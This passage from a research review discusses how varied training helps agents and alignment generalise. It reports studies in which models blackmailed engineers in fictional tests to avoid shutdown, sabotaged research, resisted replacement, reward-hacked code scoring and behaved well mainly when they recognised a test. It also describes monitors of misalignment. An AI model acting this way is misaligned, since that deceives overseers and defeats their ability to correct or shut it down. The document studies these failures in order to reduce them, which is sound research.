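This is a rare case of apparent transfer to a different kind of disturbance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model became more persistent. Their test rewards persistence, since the first call always fails and a model earns full credit by trying again with the correct tool. In real use, repeating a call that failed for lack of permission may achieve nothing. Each test task involved a single request, so the result does not show whether the benefit lasts through a long task.

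Some developers already vary harnesses when training larger systems. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls this "a form of domain randomization". The KwaiKAT team varies the format of tool calls, the handling of history and the amount of built-in planning, because a model trained in one harness may depend on how that harness does each of these. The team uses complete commercial harnesses alongside a minimal one. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) instead describes combining small, interchangeable parts into many "mini-harnesses", out of concern that production harnesses surround the model with safeguards, fixed workflows and prompts that steer its behaviour. Both approaches follow the same reasoning as Bai's experiment, but the systems' final scores reflect every part of their training, not just the varied harnesses.

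### New environments bring new tasks

Developers can also broaden training by adding environments. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that the average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5% as the number of training environments increased from 0 to 1,978, with diminishing returns. *RLVE* (2025) also expands the range of environments used in reinforcement learning. The gain in *Agent-World* is much larger than most of those from changing the harness alone, but it does not isolate the effect of varying irrelevant features.

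Suppose a developer adds a calendar environment for an agent that previously worked only with files. The new environment changes the look of the observations and the names of the tools, which are partly irrelevant features. It also introduces appointments, time zones and meeting conflicts to resolve. If the agent then does better on an office benchmark, one cannot tell from the number of environments whether it learned to tolerate unfamiliar formats or to schedule meetings.

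The rise to 38.5% also includes the benefit of reinforcement learning itself, because it is measured from a model trained on no environments. To isolate the effect of irrelevant variation, a researcher would need to compare training through one interface with training through many, keeping the tasks and the number of attempts the same. Bai's experiment comes close to this, although the model also learned planning from some of its harnesses. The diminishing returns are equally hard to interpret, because later environments may add fewer new formats, fewer new skills, or both.

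Xi and colleagues report that mixing environments gave a better overall balance than training in one, and that training in several environments one after another improved performance in the later ones with little forgetting of the earlier ones. These results may be reason enough for a developer who wants a capable general agent to add environments, but they do not show how much of the benefit would remain if the tasks stayed the same and only their presentation changed.

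### Small models and missing comparisons

The models trained in the controlled experiments on added text, harnesses and faulty tools had 3 to 30 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues saw gains at both 4 and 30 billion, but two sizes from one model family are too few to establish a trend. Liu and colleagues used only one size. Neither the result on added text nor the advantage of 18 harnesses over 243 has been independently replicated yet.

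The most capable models may also have practised in dozens of harnesses already, whereas the comparison model in Bai's experiment trained in only one. Their developers would need to know whether adding another harness improves performance in an unfamiliar one, and whether adding more tasks would use the computation better. The experiments with small models cannot show either. A direct test would train two copies of a frontier model on the same tasks with the same amount of computation, vary the harness for only one, and compare them on long assignments in a harness that neither had used.

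## Developers' reports and experiments on alignment training

An agent that works well in an unfamiliar harness may still do things its developers did not want. *Alignment training* is meant to prevent this by teaching a model to act on the values its developers intend, for example by declining harmful requests and accepting human oversight. Its data is also narrow, because developers train mostly on ordinary conversations and short tasks, but they need the model to behave well in rare situations where a wrong decision could do great harm.

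### Herd's proposal

In January 2026, *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposed treating such situations the way a trainer would treat unfamiliar forks. A program would generate many scenarios around a few critical decisions. In one, a user argues that the model must copy its own parameters out of its developer's control to avert a disaster. In another, the model realises that it could influence people to run the world in a way that almost everyone would prefer. These scenarios would broaden the training data along a relevant dimension.

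Herd would also vary the context, details and length of each scenario, and whether the model may reason before it answers. The user who wants the parameters copied might be a nurse writing two lines or an engineer at the end of a long coding session, and the right decision would be the same. These scenarios would make up only a small share of training, which would keep the cost down but cover the new situations sparsely.

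Herd does not expect this to solve alignment on its own. The approach largely leaves aside *mesa-optimisation*, in which training produces a model that pursues a goal of its own, and Herd thinks better generalisation applies more obviously to behaviour than to goals. Training a model to reason about its goals could also backfire. For example, a developer might train a system to seek power in most of its tasks, then train it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never seek power. If the system reasons well, it might decide that the second lesson was mistaken. Herd presents no experiment of his own and found little research that addressed alignment directly.

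### Tools that the model never needed

Four months later, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported an experiment close to the second half of Herd's proposal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Such tests are called *honeypots* because they tempt the model to misbehave. The model acts as an agent with tools in these tests, but nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training was chat without tools.

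The researchers began with reinforcement-learning environments in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to get around the model's safety training. The topics were diverse, but the system prompt was short or missing. They made altered versions by adding tool definitions and more varied, complex system prompts, leaving the user's message unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, like the do-nothing tools in Bai's harnesses. The researchers then trained models on mixtures with and without the altered environments and tested them on honeypots about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

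Scores improved faster when the mixture included the altered environments. The report's introduction says that the training "substantially reduced" misalignment, but its results section describes a "small but significant improvement" in the rate at which scores rose. The second description is safer because it refers to the measured curves. A faster rise also does not guarantee a better final score, since the model trained without those environments might catch up with more training.

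Some of the changes were relevant to how the model should respond. If a user asks how to open a neighbour's lock, adding an unused calendar tool doesn't change the right response. But a system prompt saying that the assistant works for a college of locksmiths offers a reason to help, which the model has to weigh. Some of the new system prompts similarly described circumstances that supposedly made it acceptable to comply. They may have given the model practice in resisting bad arguments, which is useful in a honeypot. Kutasov and colleagues describe the gain from tools and system prompts together, so the persuasive prompts could account for much of it. The result also comes from one developer's models, training methods and tests.

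Another of their findings suggests that harmlessness training had not varied the AI's name enough. In a honeypot about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". The researchers think that under another name the model partly detached from the character that safety training had shaped and fell back on how AIs behave in its pretraining text, which includes a lot of science fiction.

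### Reasons and principles

Changing the content of the model's responses had larger effects on the same kind of test. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of transcripts and measured its average rate of misbehaviour across the three honeypots.

| Fine-tuning data | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, assistant behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
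| Test-like scenarios, assistant also discusses its values (about 30 million) | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, enlarged to about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas (3 million) | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of responses | 19% |
| Advice, without the rewriting of users' messages | 2% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down similar temptations reduced the rate by only seven percentage points. The researchers then generated new responses under an extra instruction, such as to act openly and within established rules, and removed the instruction before training. In the new responses, the assistant still declined but was more likely to explain its decision in terms of its ethics and values. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

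In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the conversations look much less like the honeypots. Yet 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment.

The 28-fold difference in efficiency can't be attributed to unfamiliar-looking data alone, because the advice responses had also been improved. Claude had rewritten each one to fit the relevant part of its *constitution*, a document in which Anthropic sets out the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without this step, training on the advice data lowered the rate only from the untrained model's 22% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues describe no such rewriting for the test-like scenarios.

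Rewriting users' messages is closer to a test of surface features. Claude revised the messages to remove common patterns, such as users introducing themselves by name or giving far more background than a real person would. Skipping this step raised the rate only to 2%, which was within the margin of error. However, the messages already covered many principles and types of situation, so the result does not show that a thousand near-identical messages would have worked.

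These experiments suggest that varying surface features and giving reasons have different effects. Varying the setting can lead a model to give the same response in more situations, but it cannot improve the response. If every transcript shows an assistant declining a bribe without saying why, new settings may teach the model to decline bribes everywhere and leave it unprepared for blackmail. An explanation can show what the two cases have in common. The report does not establish whether variety or reasons contribute more, because the experiment with tools measured how quickly the model improved during reinforcement learning, while the table shows final rates after fine-tuning. Kutasov and colleagues say that the benefits of their methods add up.

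They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers believe it helped to vary the documents' format, using blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, among others. They do not report a test that changed the number of formats and kept the content fixed.

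### The same examples with different explanations

Demonstrations can be ambiguous about what a model should learn, as the yellow line was for the maze agent. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) resolved this kind of ambiguity with explanations. Between pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations, their method trains a model on synthetic documents that discuss its *model spec*, a written description of how the model should behave.

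In a small experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same statements of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second expressed more pro-American opinions on economics and culture. A trainer could also have decorrelated the two explanations by adding examples of cheap foreign cheeses and expensive American ones. More examples in which cheapness and American origin always went together would not have helped, however varied they were in other ways.

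Li and colleagues then wrote a spec about self-preservation and tested it in scenarios where a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced. The demonstrations were single chat exchanges, whereas the tests were long tasks involving tools. The table shows the rate of misaligned behaviour.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
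| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The documents helped the models generalise from chat to agentic work without any agentic demonstrations. But the spec dealt directly with the fear of termination and the temptation to justify bad means by good ends, so the training had covered the subject of the test, though not its setting. The documents' advantage also depended on the amount of fine-tuning. With the largest sets of demonstrations, up to 80,000 examples, Qwen3-32B came close to zero with or without the documents if the demonstrations included reasoning.

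Li and colleagues also compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many detailed sub-rules, matching the second in length. All three used the same amount of training data. Explanations and sub-rules both reduced misalignment, but explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this kind of reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules.

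This study shows similar effects in models that Anthropic did not build, but it is not fully independent of *Teaching Claude Why* because Kutasov was one of the study's supervisors.

### Beneficial traits in many domains

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour learned in some situations carries over to others. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write conversations that called for each trait in 12 domains. Caution about irreversible harm, for instance, might mean handling withdrawal from a medicine safely in one conversation and updating a few warehouse robots before the whole fleet in another. The principle stays the same while the circumstances change, which is the kind of variation Herd has in mind.

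The researchers replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and rewarded responses that showed the intended trait. They compared this model with one trained on only the usual data, using the same amount of computation. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently of the training data, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, and so were three losses.

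Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the varied conversations were enough by themselves by training another model on the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. A wider range of situations therefore did little unless training also rewarded the right behaviour in them.

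When the researchers used only conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding *reward hacking* in code, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of solving the problem, rose from 0.136 to 0.400. These results do not establish that the other 11 domains were unnecessary, because the 19 tests are not the same set as the 53 and the paper does not report a controlled comparison of one domain with 12. Conversations about health alone can also vary a great deal.

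The model also refused more often, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% of responses on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. This does not explain all of the improvement, since the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

### Preference tuning on unfamiliar text

Much alignment training uses *preference tuning*, in which a model learns from judgements about which responses are better. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested how preference-tuned models perform on text that differs from the text used in tuning. They trained models to summarise informal Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. Another language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person.

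Before preference tuning, Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on Reddit posts alone won 59.6% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 36.1% on news. Fine-tuning on a mixture of Reddit and news raised these figures to 61.6% and 57.3%, reducing the gap from 23.5 points to 4.3. The mixture included the kind of text used in the test, which is the simplest form of coverage. The result is little evidence of how the model would perform on a third kind of text, and the researchers did not hold the number of examples fixed.

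Part of the benefit remained after preference tuning on Reddit judgements alone. With one common method, the model fine-tuned on the mixture won 68.5% of comparisons on news, compared with 58.1% for the model fine-tuned only on Reddit. The gap between Reddit and news widened again, to 19.2 points, but this did not reflect a decline on news, since performance improved on both and simply improved more on Reddit.

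The need for varied data also depended on the model and the task. OLMo-3-7B had a gap of only four points after fine-tuning on Reddit. For both models, training on answers to engineering questions transferred well to cooking questions, at least by the judge's scores. But in one example, a model explained the vegetables under a roast turkey mainly as a way to manage fat and prevent fires. The judge often accepted such engineering-style answers as helpful, so the scores may overstate how well the models adapted.

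Training on summaries written by a larger model gave the highest scores on news, raising Llama's win rate to 83.4%. But it also made repeated summaries of the same article much more alike. Generating alignment scenarios with a single model carries a similar risk, because a large set of examples may repeat that model's habits. One reader of Herd's proposal similarly worried that generated scenarios would contain little detail and offer only obvious generalisations from human writing.

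In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that monitor other models. They found that more varied training data helped the classifiers detect some unfamiliar kinds of misalignment but not others.

### Good behaviour only in tests

Varied training might improve a model's behaviour only when the model recognises a test. The model could easily learn to use the appearance of a test as a shortcut if training rewarded ethical behaviour mainly in elaborate, artificial dilemmas.

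A reader raised this objection with Herd, noting that Anthropic seemed to have tried his approach with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and made the model more aware of tests. Herd agreed that the attempt had apparently backfired and called this bad news for alignment. He suspected that the training examples were too few and too similar in form, so the model could easily recognise them. He replied that more varied contexts should help, but he was not sure how much.

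Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations far from those scenarios, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on Anthropic's published assessment of that model, describes a more direct check, in which Anthropic altered the models' internal activity to suppress signs that they recognised a test. Sonnet 4.5 then misbehaved more often, while the behaviour of Opus 4.5 hardly changed.

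The commentary tentatively suggests that Opus 4.5 relied less on thinking it was being tested because its training used ordinary chats about users' dilemmas. Opus 4.5 still mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, so the training had not made it less aware of tests. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two models differed in many other ways and the intervention reduced the remarks about testing without eliminating them. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

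Sixteen of the 53 tests in OpenAI's study used data from real use of its models, which should look less artificial. The model trained on beneficial traits did better on 14 of them. The average gain across these 16 tests was 3.6 percentage points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The smaller gain could mean that some of the improvement depends on recognising a test, or that the tests based on real use left less room to improve. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out that awareness of testing contributed to their results.

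Even good behaviour in real use would not show what goal a model has. Researchers would need to do the equivalent of moving the coin in CoinRun, by creating a situation where a model whose goal is to look good would act differently from one whose goal is to do good. The model must also be unable to tell that the situation was arranged.
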